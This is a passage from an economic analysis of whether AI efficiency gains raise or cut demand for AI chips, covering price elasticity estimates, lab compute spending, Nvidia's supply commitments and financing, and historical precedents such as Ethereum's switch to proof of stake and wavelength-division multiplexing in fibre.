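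Economists call the extra use the rebound and usually express it as a share of the expected saving. In the tenfold example with an elasticity of 0.5, compute would fall by 90% if usage stayed the same, but it falls by only 68%, so the rebound is about a quarter of the expected saving. When the rebound exceeds 100%, total compute rises, which is called the Jevons paradox or, among energy economists, backfire.

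Backfire seems to be the exception today. According to Matthew Barnett's early 2025 essay for Epoch AI, most empirical studies of modern energy markets find a rebound smaller than the saving, so efficiency does reduce energy use. He adds that results differ widely between markets. More efficient use of water has often raised total consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved drivers money.

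These examples suggest that the amount of unmet need matters. A driver with a more efficient car still has a limited number of places to go. When Jevons was writing, most uses of steam were still too expensive for most people, and AI looks more like that. Hull and Sattath cite Galvin, who argues that computing can show large rebounds because cheaper calculation creates new applications. But some rebound doesn't increase chip sales. Energy studies also count the fuel people use when they spend their savings on something else, such as a flight, whereas a company that spends its AI savings on office furniture doesn't buy any more chips.

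### Barnett's case that savings raise spending

Barnett wrote his essay after DeepSeek's cheap models had led commentators to predict that AI labs would buy fewer GPUs. He expects them to buy more, but he doesn't rely on the Jevons paradox, since no economic law makes consumption rise with efficiency. He argues that the result depends on how easily companies can replace other inputs with AI. If they can do so easily (an elasticity of substitution above one), they shift so much of their budget to AI as it gets cheaper that they spend more on it overall. If they can use AI only alongside other inputs (an elasticity below one), they spend less. As long as AI compute is a small part of the economy, this is nearly the same test as the price elasticity used above.

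The economist William Nordhaus found that the cost of computing, after inflation, fell by a factor of more than one trillion between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of US GDP in 1959 to about 1% by 2000, so for four decades people responded to cheaper computing by spending a larger share of their income on it. After the dot-com crash the share declined, and by early 2025 it was about 0.6%, even though computing had kept getting cheaper.

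Barnett's suggested explanation is that the market became saturated. People who had never owned a mobile phone had a good reason to buy one, but once they had it, they had little use for a second. He concedes that the same could happen with AI. Once nearly everyone has a good chatbot for routine tasks, halving the compute it needs would mostly reduce total compute use.

He thinks AI is still in its growth phase. Over roughly a decade of deep learning, the compute needed for a given ability fell fast while spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold. He argues that if efficiency reduced spending, gains that large should have made spending fall. He gives two reasons why they didn't.

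A better method lets a laboratory expect a more capable model from a training run of any size, including the largest. This performance effect makes very large runs more attractive, and Barnett thinks most of DeepSeek's inventions had this effect. Distillation has what he calls the access effect, which lets more people use an ability that already exists but gives nobody a new reason to build a bigger model.

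Through the substitution effect, cheaper AI can take over work that companies now pay people or other software to do. Companies then spend more on running models, even though each one costs less to run.

Barnett reasons that if AI could eventually do all human work, companies would be willing to spend about as much on compute as they now spend on wages. Wages are about 60% of US GDP, a hundred times the share spent on computing hardware when he wrote.

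His distinction between performance and access helps sort the methods described in the previous section. The Transformer had an enormous effect on performance. Rounding a model's parameters, reusing its calculations and distilling it mostly improve access, by producing the same answers with less computing. Providers can also install these methods fastest, so a shock that arrived within weeks would probably come from the methods that give laboratories the least reason to buy more chips.

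Efficiency and spending on chips rose together over the past decade, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that one caused the other. Better products, new customers, rivalry between laboratories and willing investors also pushed spending up, and sales figures can't separate these causes. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If efficiency tripled each year and the price of compute didn't change, an elasticity of 1.5 would mean that efficiency gains alone raised demand for compute 1.7-fold a year, and other causes would need to raise it only another 1.4-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, efficiency gains alone would cut demand by 42% a year, and other causes would need to raise it 4.3-fold. Chip sales would be the same in both cases, but an unexpected tenfold efficiency gain would more than triple demand for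 compute in the first case and cut it by two-thirds in the second.

Chip spending may also lead to efficiency gains. Researchers need a lot of compute to find better methods, so some of the gains probably happened because laboratories had bought so many chips.

The comparison with wages is more useful as an upper limit on spending than as a forecast. If a model could do an accountant's job with $100 of compute a year, competition between AI providers would push the price towards $100, whatever the accountant used to earn. Spending would approach the wage bill only if compute remained scarce or people found far more work for AI to do. Barnett says the whole debate depends on whether AI keeps creating economic value, and his conclusion would reverse if progress stopped at roughly today's chatbots.

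Spending has not stalled since he wrote. AI capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year, or nearly 1% of world GDP and 3% of US GDP, according to Clawdbytes's (2026) summary of an Epoch AI analysis. That is well above the peak that spending on computers reached in 2000, although the AI figure covers much more than computers and much of the money goes to projects outside the United States.

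### How buyers respond when AI gets cheaper

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure the response. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection and pay per token.

The best models are both expensive and popular, so simply comparing prices with use would be misleading. The researchers instead looked at open models, which several companies sell in identical form at different prices. Using 32,539 daily observations, they compared how many tokens each company sold of the same model on the same day, adjusting for speed and lasting differences between sellers. They estimated an elasticity of 1.11, meaning that a 1% lower price went with about 1.1% more tokens sold. Without adjusting for model quality, the estimate was 0.55. The margin of error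 around 1.11 runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so total spending could either fall or rise as prices drop.

Even 1.11 is probably too high for this question. If one of five sellers cuts its price by 10% and sells 11% more, most of the new business may come from the other four. If all five make the same cut, customers have no new reason to switch, and total use rises only if they want to use more AI. OpenRouter's software also sends many requests to cheap sellers automatically, which makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues conclude that their results count against the Jevons paradox in the short run. They don't rule it out over longer periods, because companies take time to decide whether and how to use AI.

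They also looked at what happened when new models came out. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the previous version fell by almost as much as use of the new one rose. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, rival models lost little business and total use seemed to grow. That fits the idea that low prices lead people to use AI for new work, although the researchers had no control group for either release.

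A much larger price cut came in the summer of 2026. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes the effect of discounts on two of OpenAI's models from 27 July to 14 August. For most of that time, customers paid about 90% less for Luna, the smallest model, and 60% less for Terra, the middle one. Luna's daily token use rose 13.8-fold and Terra's 5.6-fold. Use of Sol, the most powerful model, rose only 1.1-fold at full price, so the discounts explain most of the growth in the other two. Customers therefore spent roughly 1.4 times as much on Luna as before and 2.2 times as much on Terra.

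This is a less clear case of the Jevons paradox than OpenRouter's title suggests. Terra and Luna together went from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens on the platform, but about three-quarters of that gain in share came from other laboratories. Most rivals' token counts still rose a little, so some of the extra use may have been new, but the study can't show how much. OpenRouter reported that use stayed high in the six days after the sale, mostly because of a few very large customers. By then OpenAI had also cut its own list prices, so Luna remained far cheaper than in early July.

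These numbers also come from an unusual group of customers. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes OpenRouter's customers as the most price-sensitive part of the market, since they are developers who want to be able to switch. Large companies with negotiated contracts probably react more slowly.

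Other evidence suggests customers care about more than price. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, and Tunguz (2025) quotes its finding of "weak price elasticity". Open models cost 10 to 100 times less than closed ones, yet held only 22 to 25% of use. This shows how readily customers trade quality for price, but not how much more they would use if all models became cheaper.

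Hull and Sattath collected three sets of elasticity estimates for cloud computing in general. An early estimate, for Amazon's cloud in 2013, was 1.2, and the recent ones are all or nearly all below one. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), an energy forecast, assumes an elasticity between 0.2 and 0.7 for AI computing, on the grounds that compute is a small part of what an AI service is worth to its users, so its price has little influence on them.

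| Source | What the number describes | Elasticity | Compute demanded after a tenfold gain, if the number applied to all AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demirer and colleagues | Choice between sellers of the same open model | 1.11 | 1.3 times |
| Hull and Sattath, on Amazon's cloud in 2013 | Early rented computers | 1.2 | 1.6 times |
| Hull and Sattath, on recent cloud studies | Rented computers | 0.5–0.94 | 0.32–0.87 |
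| *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* | An assumption, not a measurement | 0.2–0.7 | 0.16–0.50 |

None of these estimates covers the whole AI market over several years, which is what a chip maker would want to know. For the first months after a shock, a figure somewhat below one seems the safer guess.

### Tokens, prices and revenue

AI use is growing so fast that it can make the elasticity look huge. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenRouter's customers used 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026, nearly 14,000 times as many. The price of a given level of quality fell by about 70% a year while revenue on the platform grew about twelvefold in a year, so customers must have bought about 40 times as much quality-adjusted output. Attributing all of that growth to lower prices would give an elasticity of about three. But OpenRouter was also attracting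 customers from elsewhere, and its revenue grew faster than that of the largest AI developers.

Spending by ordinary companies has risen quickly too. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) puts enterprise spending on generative AI at $37 billion in 2025, 3.2 times the 2024 figure. It also reports that the median business in payment data from the finance company Ramp spent four times as much on AI in February 2026 as a year earlier. Over that period, at least, customers spent more on AI even though models got cheaper.

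Token counts are a poor guide to what people would pay for. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) estimates that token use grows four to seven times a year and, after subtracting efficiency gains of 30 to 45% a year, that hardware demand grows 2.5 to 5 times. But the largest token count includes AI summaries that the operator adds to search results whether or not anyone asked for them, and a company can stop adding these to save money. The paper also treats a peak in hardware demand around 2028 as at least as likely as its main forecast. Its efficiency figure is far below the twofold to tenfold yearly gains that most researchers estimate, and faster gains would leave less growth in hardware demand.

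Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4, the leading model in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. But the average price customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, because they moved to better models as these appeared. The typical model in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 that year on the researchers' index of ability.

Meanwhile, the best models are getting more expensive. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as the model before it. *GPT-5.5 Price Increase* (Summerville, 2026) found that customers who switched paid 49 to 92% more, rather than double, because the new model gave shorter answers to long prompts. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, double the price of Opus 5. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Google had scheduled the prices of its two main Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December. By contrast,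 two small models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, sell for 50 cents per million output tokens.

An efficiency gain that applies only to old abilities can leave spending on the newest ones unchanged. Customers who use the savings to move up to a better model keep up demand for chips. But not everybody wants the best model. In December 2025, nine-tenths of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models scoring about 0.6 or less on the index, when the best scored above 0.7. Programmers used the most capable models, while people translating text or asking trivia questions used much weaker ones. For translation, AI may already be close to the point that mobile phones reached, where lower prices mostly save users money.

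### What laboratories do with their savings

The response to savings has been clearer in research and training, where laboratories decide how much compute to use. GPT-5 was probably the first GPT that OpenAI trained with less compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to better post-training techniques. In its hypothetical example, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, $20 million and $2 million respectively would have given about the same ability.

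OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a larger model immediately, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and competitors were close behind. It used a smaller model so that it could release sooner. To outsiders, OpenAI appeared to need fewer chips.

OpenAI went on to use far more chips. Epoch AI estimates that its spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments. OpenAI's whole computing fleet roughly quadrupled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and about half of it went to serving users. The company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

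OpenAI has since returned to pre-training too. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was the first model since GPT-4.5 with a completely retrained base, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*. That doesn't show how large the new run was. Across the industry, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, Epoch AI reports.

Savings on running models reach customers more directly. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced price cuts of 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra. GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten some of the software that runs the models, which helped cut the cost of serving Sol by 20%, but OpenAI didn't lower Sol's price. It said that meeting demand takes "both more compute and more productive compute". A 20% saving can't explain all of Luna's price cut, and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6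 prices* (2026) points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open models as another cause. A price cut made for that reason raises use without saving compute, which is good for chip makers.

Laboratories behave this way partly because they are racing each other. A laboratory that spends all the money it can raise on compute will buy the same number of chips after an efficiency gain and get a better model out of them, which is the case of an elasticity of one. An efficiency gain then changes its chip purchases only if it changes how much investors will give it. Investors and customers have given Anthropic enough money to spend nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about four times as much as a year before. Epoch AI's estimates of efficiency also continued to rise over that period.

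Some owners do have chips to spare. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built with the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and part of Colossus 2. *Memory Scarcity* treats such deals as a warning, because a company that rents out its chips has concluded that it doesn't need them all. So far, though, another AI lab has wanted the spare chips.

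Epoch AI estimates that the five largest AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of the other users aren't competing to build the most advanced AI, so they have more reason to spend less on chips when each task needs less computing. The largest developers also can't expand at their recent pace for long. For them to keep quadrupling their compute every year, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure annually, starting from $1 trillion in 2027. If the money runs short, more of the improvement in AI will have to come from efficiency and less from new chips.

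## Why could chip orders fall sharply while AI use keeps growing?

Because chips last for years, chip makers' sales depend on how much compute buyers want to add to what they already have. Orders can therefore collapse while total compute in use is still rising.

### Orders follow growth

Suppose all the AI chips in service supply 100 units of compute, and owners retire 20 units a year. Buyers want 160 units by the end of the year, so they order 80 to add to the 80 left after retirements.

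Now suppose a new method unexpectedly cuts the compute per task by 31%, and people use AI as much as planned. Work that would have taken 160 units takes about 110. Buyers still have 80, so they order 30, which is 62.5% less than planned. Yet AI does 60% more work than a year ago, and compute in use still grows by 10%.

Orders also fall below the previous year's. The base had been growing 60% a year, which took 50 new units last year, so chip sales fall 40% when investors expected them to rise 60%.

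Half of this drop in orders is temporary. If compute goes back to growing 60% a year, buyers order a record 88 units the following year, but they would have ordered 128 without the new method. The one-time saving leaves orders 62.5% lower than they would have been in the first year and about 31% lower in each later year.

People would probably use AI more once it got cheaper. The table repeats the example for different price elasticities, assuming that the price of a task falls as fast as the compute it needs.

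| Elasticity | Growth in AI use | Compute needed | Chip orders | Compared with plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 110 | 30 | 62.5% lower |
| 0.5 | 93% | 133 | 53 | 34% lower |
| 0.8 | 115% | 149 | 69 | 14% lower |
| 1 | 132% | 160 | 80 | the same |
| 1.3 | 159% | 179 | 99 | 24% higher |

The evidence on AI prices suggests an elasticity somewhat below one in the first months. At an elasticity of 0.8, orders would be 14% below plan but still 37% above last year's 50 units. They would fall below last year's level only if the unexpected efficiency gain were more than about 2.8-fold. At an elasticity of 0.5, a gain of about 1.5-fold would be enough.

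### Buyers commit before they know what they need

Compute per task could end up 31% lower than chip buyers expect without any breakthrough. Suppose they expect it to fall threefold over the coming year, and it falls 4.35-fold. Both rates are well inside the range of twofold to tenfold that most researchers estimate, but at the faster rate each task needs 31% less compute than buyers planned for. If buyers have to order two years ahead and make the same mistake in both years, the gap grows to 52%. Buyers order chips a year or more ahead, but a provider can install some new software in days.

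Nvidia has to guess even further ahead, because it reserves memory and factory capacity before its customers order. In its August filing, Nvidia (2026) said it had secured supply to meet demand "for the next several years". A year ago, its commitments were much smaller and shorter-term. The October 2025 figure comes from Boardroom Alpha's copy of Nvidia's results. Nvidia then expected to pay nearly all of it within about fifteen months, according to the filing excerpts in *Wiki/Primary documents*.

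| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Revenue that quarter | Quarters of production the commitments would pay for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | $50 billion | $57 billion | 3 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $82 billion | 6 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96 billion | 12 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $116 billion | 13 |

The last column uses each quarter's cost of production, so its figures would shrink if sales grow as Nvidia expects. Some of the agreements also let Nvidia cancel or reschedule before it places firm orders. If it did, its suppliers, mainly the memory makers and TSMC, would bear part of any cut.

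Nvidia has already seen what happens when orders for just one of its chips stop. In 2025 the US government began to require export licences for the H20, which Nvidia made for China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter for chips it couldn't sell and supplies it had promised to buy. The charge equalled about a tenth of its revenue for the quarter.

### Buyers can cancel together

When chips are scarce, a buyer who needs 80 units may order 120, hoping 80 will arrive. If a new method then cuts the real need to 30, the buyer cancels 90, so orders fall by 75% while the real need falls by 62.5%.

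Outsiders can't easily see how much of this padding exists, but there are hints of it in the memory market. In late 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told memory makers that they would take whatever was available at any price, and Lenovo was holding about 50% more memory than normal. Companies that buy this way during a shortage can easily stop buying once it ends. This is weaker evidence of padding in accelerator orders, because there are fewer buyers and Nvidia can ask each one how it plans to use the chips.

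Orders could also fall sharply because there are few buyers. Three direct customers accounted for 44% of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of its fiscal year, though some direct customers assemble systems for other companies. The final buyers compete with each other and read the same research, so they would probably revise their plans in the same few weeks.

Neoclouds could lose business first. Nvidia says its sales to neoclouds are growing partly because hyperscalers rent from them. A hyperscaler with spare capacity can let a rental contract lapse before it cuts its own chip orders, and the neocloud then has no reason to expand.

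### Old chips compete with new ones

After a 31% saving, the 100 units already in service can do work that used to take 145. Their owners have already paid for them, so they gain from renting them out at any price above the cost of electricity and upkeep. The rent on a new chip also has to cover its purchase price. Owners of old chips can therefore undercut anyone renting out new ones, and buyers have little reason to order many new chips until rents recover.

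GPU rental prices should fall before chip orders do, because rents can change daily while orders follow budgets and contracts. A fall in rents would be one of the best early signs of an efficiency shock if AI use is holding up. Cloud providers had sold out of GPUs in August, so owners had little reason to cut rents then.

### What keeps orders up

If buyers and researchers can misjudge efficiency this badly, surprises of 31% are probably fairly common. Nvidia's sales have still doubled in a year, partly because AI use is growing and partly because chips are in short supply.

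Suppose buyers want 80 units but manufacturers can deliver only 50. If the new method cuts the need to 30, demand falls by 62.5% but deliveries fall by only 40%. If manufacturers could deliver only 30, their sales wouldn't change and only the waiting list would disappear. Nvidia reported in August that it was still short of supply. But padded orders make a waiting list look longer than it is, and the padding doesn't protect chip makers.

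Contracts mostly delay the drop in orders. In the example, suppose buyers have to accept all 80 units. They end the year with 160 units but need only 110, so nearly a third of their compute sits idle. If their needs then grow 60%, to 176, and they retire 32 units, they order 48 the next year instead of the 128 they would have ordered without the new method. That is again 62.5% below plan, but a year later.

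The extra year can still matter a lot because companies may need that long to find new uses for cheaper AI. If use catches up by then, orders needn't fall at all.

Nvidia has agreements with large customers that run over several quarters. It has given some of them more time to pay, which helped raise the amount customers owe it from $38 billion in January to $63 billion in July. Nvidia would probably rather reschedule a delivery than sue one of its largest customers, so these agreements may be more flexible than their written terms suggest.

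Power and buildings also limit how fast orders can change. Nvidia warns that customers may postpone purchases because they lack land, electricity or finished data centres, which take years to arrange. If an operator wants more chips than its buildings can power, more efficient software reduces how many it wants without changing how many it orders. It may also keep replacing old chips, since newer ones do more work with the same electricity.

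Retiring old chips early can fill some of the gap. If owners in the example scrap 35 old units instead of 20, they order 45, and the shortfall is 44%. I don't expect too much from this, since rents low enough to make an old chip not worth running also make a new one harder to pay for.

The speed of adoption matters more, and a method that needs a new training run can take months to reach customers. If the same 31% saving spreads evenly over three years, buyers order 61 units in the first year. That is 23% below plan but above last year's 50, so chip makers would still report growth.

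### The memory shortage

The shortage is worst in memory. Manufacturers cut production after a slump in 2022 and 2023, just before AI demand rose sharply. They then moved factory capacity to HBM, which takes more capacity per unit of memory than ordinary DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. DRAM prices rose 172% during 2025. In March 2026 the chairman of SK Group, SK Hynix's parent, said that supply was 20% below demand and that the shortage would last until 2030.

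On those figures, total demand for memory could fall by a fifth before factories had any to spare. Phones and PCs need memory too, so an AI method would have to cut AI's memory use by more than a fifth to lower total demand that much. Some methods reduce calculation but use more memory, so they wouldn't hurt memory makers.

Memory analyst Jim Handy argues in Electronic Design's *What Happens When Hyperscalers Take Their Foot Off the Accelerator?* (2025) that when a DRAM shortage turns into a surplus, prices drop to the cost of production in about two quarters, often by 60%. A company that sold 10% more memory at 60% lower prices would take in 56% less money. Handy also expects a pause by hyperscalers to lead to cancelled GPU orders and a smaller but still drastic fall in shipments.

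He thought that pause might come in 2026, though he admitted he could be very wrong. Nvidia's sales doubled instead. His point about prices is based on many past cycles and doesn't depend on that forecast.

Nvidia's memory commitments had reached $160 billion by August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. The company expects its gross margin to fall from about 75% to 71–72% this quarter, according to secwatch.observer, and expensive memory is a likely reason. If Nvidia agreed to fixed prices, a memory surplus would leave it paying shortage prices while its competitors could buy memory cheaply.

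### Nvidia pays for some of its own demand

Some of Nvidia's customers can buy its chips only because Nvidia helps them raise the money. *Nvidia looked invincible. Now it's showing cracks* (Tully, 2025) describes two early deals. Nvidia promised to buy up to $6.3 billion of computing capacity from CoreWeave if CoreWeave couldn't rent it to anyone else. Nvidia also planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages. For every $10 billion from Nvidia, OpenAI would add $40 billion, and about $30 billion of that $50 billion would be spent on Nvidia's chips.

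The support has since grown a lot. Nvidia's August filing gives these amounts:

| Type of support | Amount | Nvidia's risk if demand falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares in AI and related companies | $99 billion, plus $25 billion promised | The shares lose value |
| Agreements to rent capacity from AI clouds that buy its systems | $36 billion | It pays for capacity nobody else wants |
| Guarantees of customers' lease and power payments | Up to $108.5 billion | It pays part of the bill if a customer defaults |
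| Data-centre leases it plans to hand over to others | $20 billion | It may be stuck with the leases |

Some of the companies in the first row are not customers. Nearly all of the guarantees cover one campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease, and its first phase should open in fiscal 2029. By November, Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers totaled $540 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

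At first this support would slow a fall in orders. Under the rental agreements, a cloud company can rent its chips to someone else whenever it gets a better rate, and otherwise Nvidia pays for them. That gives the company a minimum income and a reason to keep buying chips. The agreements could also hide early trouble, because chips that Nvidia rents aren't offered to other customers, which would push down market rents.

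Nvidia could afford the direct cost. The rental agreements typically last six years, so $36 billion comes to about $6 billion a year, and Nvidia earned $65 billion in the October quarter alone. The bigger risk is to the orders that depend on this help. Nvidia believes AI clouds and model developers have plenty of demand for compute but can't borrow on good terms. It has signed preliminary agreements with large investors to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. If an efficiency shock cut the value of the chips that secure such loans, lenders could lend less, and orders would fall even from customers who still wanted the compute.

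Jay Goldberg, an analyst who had the only "sell" rating on Nvidia at the time, told Tully that "Nvidia is buying demand here." That goes too far for the hyperscalers, which brought in more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and mostly fund their own purchases, but it is fairer for some of Nvidia's other customers. Jensen Huang had reportedly begun to doubt that Nvidia could sustain its aggressive purchasing before he left as chief executive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*.

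### When a gradual saving becomes a sudden drop

The effect of an unexpected saving on chip orders also depends on how fast buyers were planning to grow. In the example, they planned to add 60% to their compute. The next table applies the same 31% saving to slower and faster growth. The fastest row matches the recent growth in the raw capacity of the world's AI chips, about 2.6-fold a year.

| Planned growth in compute | Planned orders | Fall in orders with no extra use | Fall at an elasticity of 0.8 |
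| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 40 | 93% | 21% |
| 60% | 80 | 62% | 14% |
| 160% | 180 | 45% | 10% |

Chip makers are therefore more vulnerable to efficiency gains as the boom slows, because orders then come mainly from replacements and modest growth, which a saving can more easily offset. At 20% growth, an unexpected one-third cut in the chips needed for the same work would eliminate new orders if it led to no extra use.

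Chip orders would drop suddenly if buyers had ordered far ahead on a wrong forecast, the new method spread within weeks, and supply had already caught up with demand. In late 2026 supply has not caught up, so a surprise of this size would probably shorten waiting lists more than it cut deliveries. Nvidia's $390 billion of commitments should help end the shortage over the next few years, and the largest AI developers can't keep quadrupling their compute for long. If the shortage ends at about the same time as that growth slows, an efficiency gain that would barely affect chip orders today could cut them sharply.

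## Has a technical advance ever wiped out demand for hardware before?

A technical advance has wiped out demand for hardware once, but only for one use of one kind of chip. In September 2022 the cryptocurrency network Ethereum changed its software and stopped needing the millions of GPUs it had relied on. In the late 1990s, sending many signals down one optical fibre let buyers do the same work with far less equipment, as did running several servers' work on one machine in the 2000s. Equipment sales fell in both cases, but partly because of recessions and, in the case of fibre, debt and bad forecasts.

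### Ethereum stops using GPUs

Ethereum keeps a shared record of transactions on thousands of computers. Until 2022 it used a system called proof of work, or mining, in which computers raced to solve a puzzle and the winner added the next batch of transactions and earned new coins. An attacker would have needed more computing power than all the honest miners combined to falsify the record. The puzzle required a lot of memory access, which suited ordinary graphics cards.

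Under the replacement, proof of stake, anyone who wants to add transactions puts up coins as a deposit and can lose them by cheating. The deposits do the job that the computing used to do. Developers ran the new system alongside the old one from December 2020 and switched over on 15 September 2022, according to *The Merge*, the Ethereum Foundation's account. *The Merge* estimates that the network's energy use fell by about 99.95%. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Ethereum Merge* puts the fall in electricity use at 99.99% on the day of the switch.

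About 20 million GPUs were mining Ethereum before the Merge, according to Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge*. Growth in Ethereum's use couldn't bring that work back, because the system that replaced mining needs no GPUs however many transactions it handles. After an ordinary efficiency gain, each task still needs some compute, so enough extra use can make up for the savings.

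Some miners moved to smaller cryptocurrencies that still used proof of work. In *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge*, Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023) tracked the computing power on each network for five months, using a common unit. At the peak, at least 41% of Ethereum's mining power had moved to other networks, and at least 12% was still there in March 2023. These networks pay out a set number of coins however many people mine, so more miners had to share much the same money, and income per unit of computing fell 87.7%.

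### Graphics cards and Nvidia after the switch

Tom's Hardware tracked the prices of used graphics cards on eBay before the switch and again afterward, in *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023). The table shows average prices for two cards that miners used, Nvidia's RTX 3080 and AMD's older RX 5700 XT.

| Period in 2022 | RTX 3080 | RX 5700 XT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August | $665 | $276 |
| 1–14 September | $609 | $218 |
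| All of September | $585 | $206 |
| October | $562 | $177 |
| November | $594 | $167 |

The RTX 3080 lost 11% between August and November, and the older card lost 39%. Gamers still wanted the RTX 3080, which probably limited its fall. Nvidia also contributed to both declines by announcing its next generation of cards within a week of Ethereum's switch.

GPU prices had already fallen much further before the switch. Harper reports in *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?* that the RTX 3080 lost 60% of its value between August 2021 and August 2022. Ethereum's coin lost about two-thirds of its value between November 2021 and the switch, which made mining less profitable. The pandemic chip shortage was also easing.

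But the coin's falling price can't explain all of this. Harper notes that graphics cards kept getting cheaper through the summer of 2022 even while mining income recovered, and that many miners were selling early to avoid the rush. The coming switch therefore caused some of the earlier decline, though nobody can say exactly how much. Harper expected prices to fall another 15% to 50% by the end of the year, but by November the RTX 3080 was only 2% cheaper than in the two weeks before the switch.

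Nvidia's sales followed a similar pattern. Its gaming revenue, which included sales of most of the cards that miners bought, fell 44% in the quarter that ended in July 2022, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia Q2 FY23 results*. It fell another 23% in the next quarter, to $1.57 billion, half the level of a year earlier. About three-quarters of the six-month dollar decline came before Ethereum switched. In its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results*, Nvidia blamed the economy and Chinese lockdowns, and said the switch "may have contributed" to sales of used cards, which could have hurt demand for its cheaper products.

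Nvidia had reason to play down its dependence on miners, because shareholders were suing it over what it had told them about mining demand in 2017 and 2018. It also couldn't tell what most buyers did with their cards. The only clear figure is for chips it sold only for mining, which brought in $550 million in fiscal 2022, or 2% of the company's revenue, and almost nothing the year after, according to Nvidia's *2023 Annual Report*.

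Other evidence points to a general slump. Dow (2022), in *Add-in board unit sales continue to slide in Q3*, reports that graphics board shipments fell by a third in one quarter and attributes the drop to a correction after people had bought PCs to work from home. The research firm's president blamed suppliers for making too many boards.

Nvidia's revenue for the year was flat, because a 41% rise in data-centre sales made up for a 27% fall in gaming. Its shares fell to about half their January level by October 2022 but recovered most of the loss within months. Investors lost 11% over the full fiscal year, compared with 15% for the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies. Revenue then rose 126% in fiscal 2024 as the company sold GPUs for AI (Nvidia, 2024). Kiffer and colleagues mention two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, that also switched their GPUs to AI and other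 heavy computing, though both reported major losses.

### Many colours in one fibre

An optical fibre carries data as pulses of laser light. Early systems sent one stream of pulses down each fibre, so an operator that needed more capacity had to use another fibre. Wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM) sends several streams at once, each in a slightly different colour. A device at one end combines the colours, and one at the other end separates them. A new kind of amplifier could boost all the colours together, so operators didn't need separate equipment along the route for each stream.

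The gains came quickly. Hecht reports in *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* that the first WDM systems reached the market in 1996, when the equipment maker Ciena could fit 16 colours into a fibre. The busiest routes then carried 2.5 gigabits a second per colour, so 16 colours carried 40 gigabits a second. In early 1998 Lucent, another equipment maker, was promising 40 colours at 10 gigabits a second each by the end of the year. The total, 400 gigabits a second, would be 160 times what a fibre with one colour had carried.

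Unlike a better AI method, WDM required new equipment. It reduced the need for new cable, which was bad for Corning, the largest fibre maker. But it increased sales for companies such as Lucent, Nortel and JDS Uniphase, which made the lasers, amplifiers and filters, so the efficiency gain contributed to their boom.

The operators also built far too much, because they believed internet traffic was doubling every 90 to 100 days. Hecht traces the claim to a 1996 report by the phone company WorldCom. It may have been true for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but AT&T's internet traffic only doubled in all of 1997. Traffic that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. An operator that planned two years ahead at that rate would have built for 256 times its current traffic, when traffic doubling once a year would have grown only fourfold. Carriers stopped publishing their traffic figures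 once they had to compete, so no operator could check the total.

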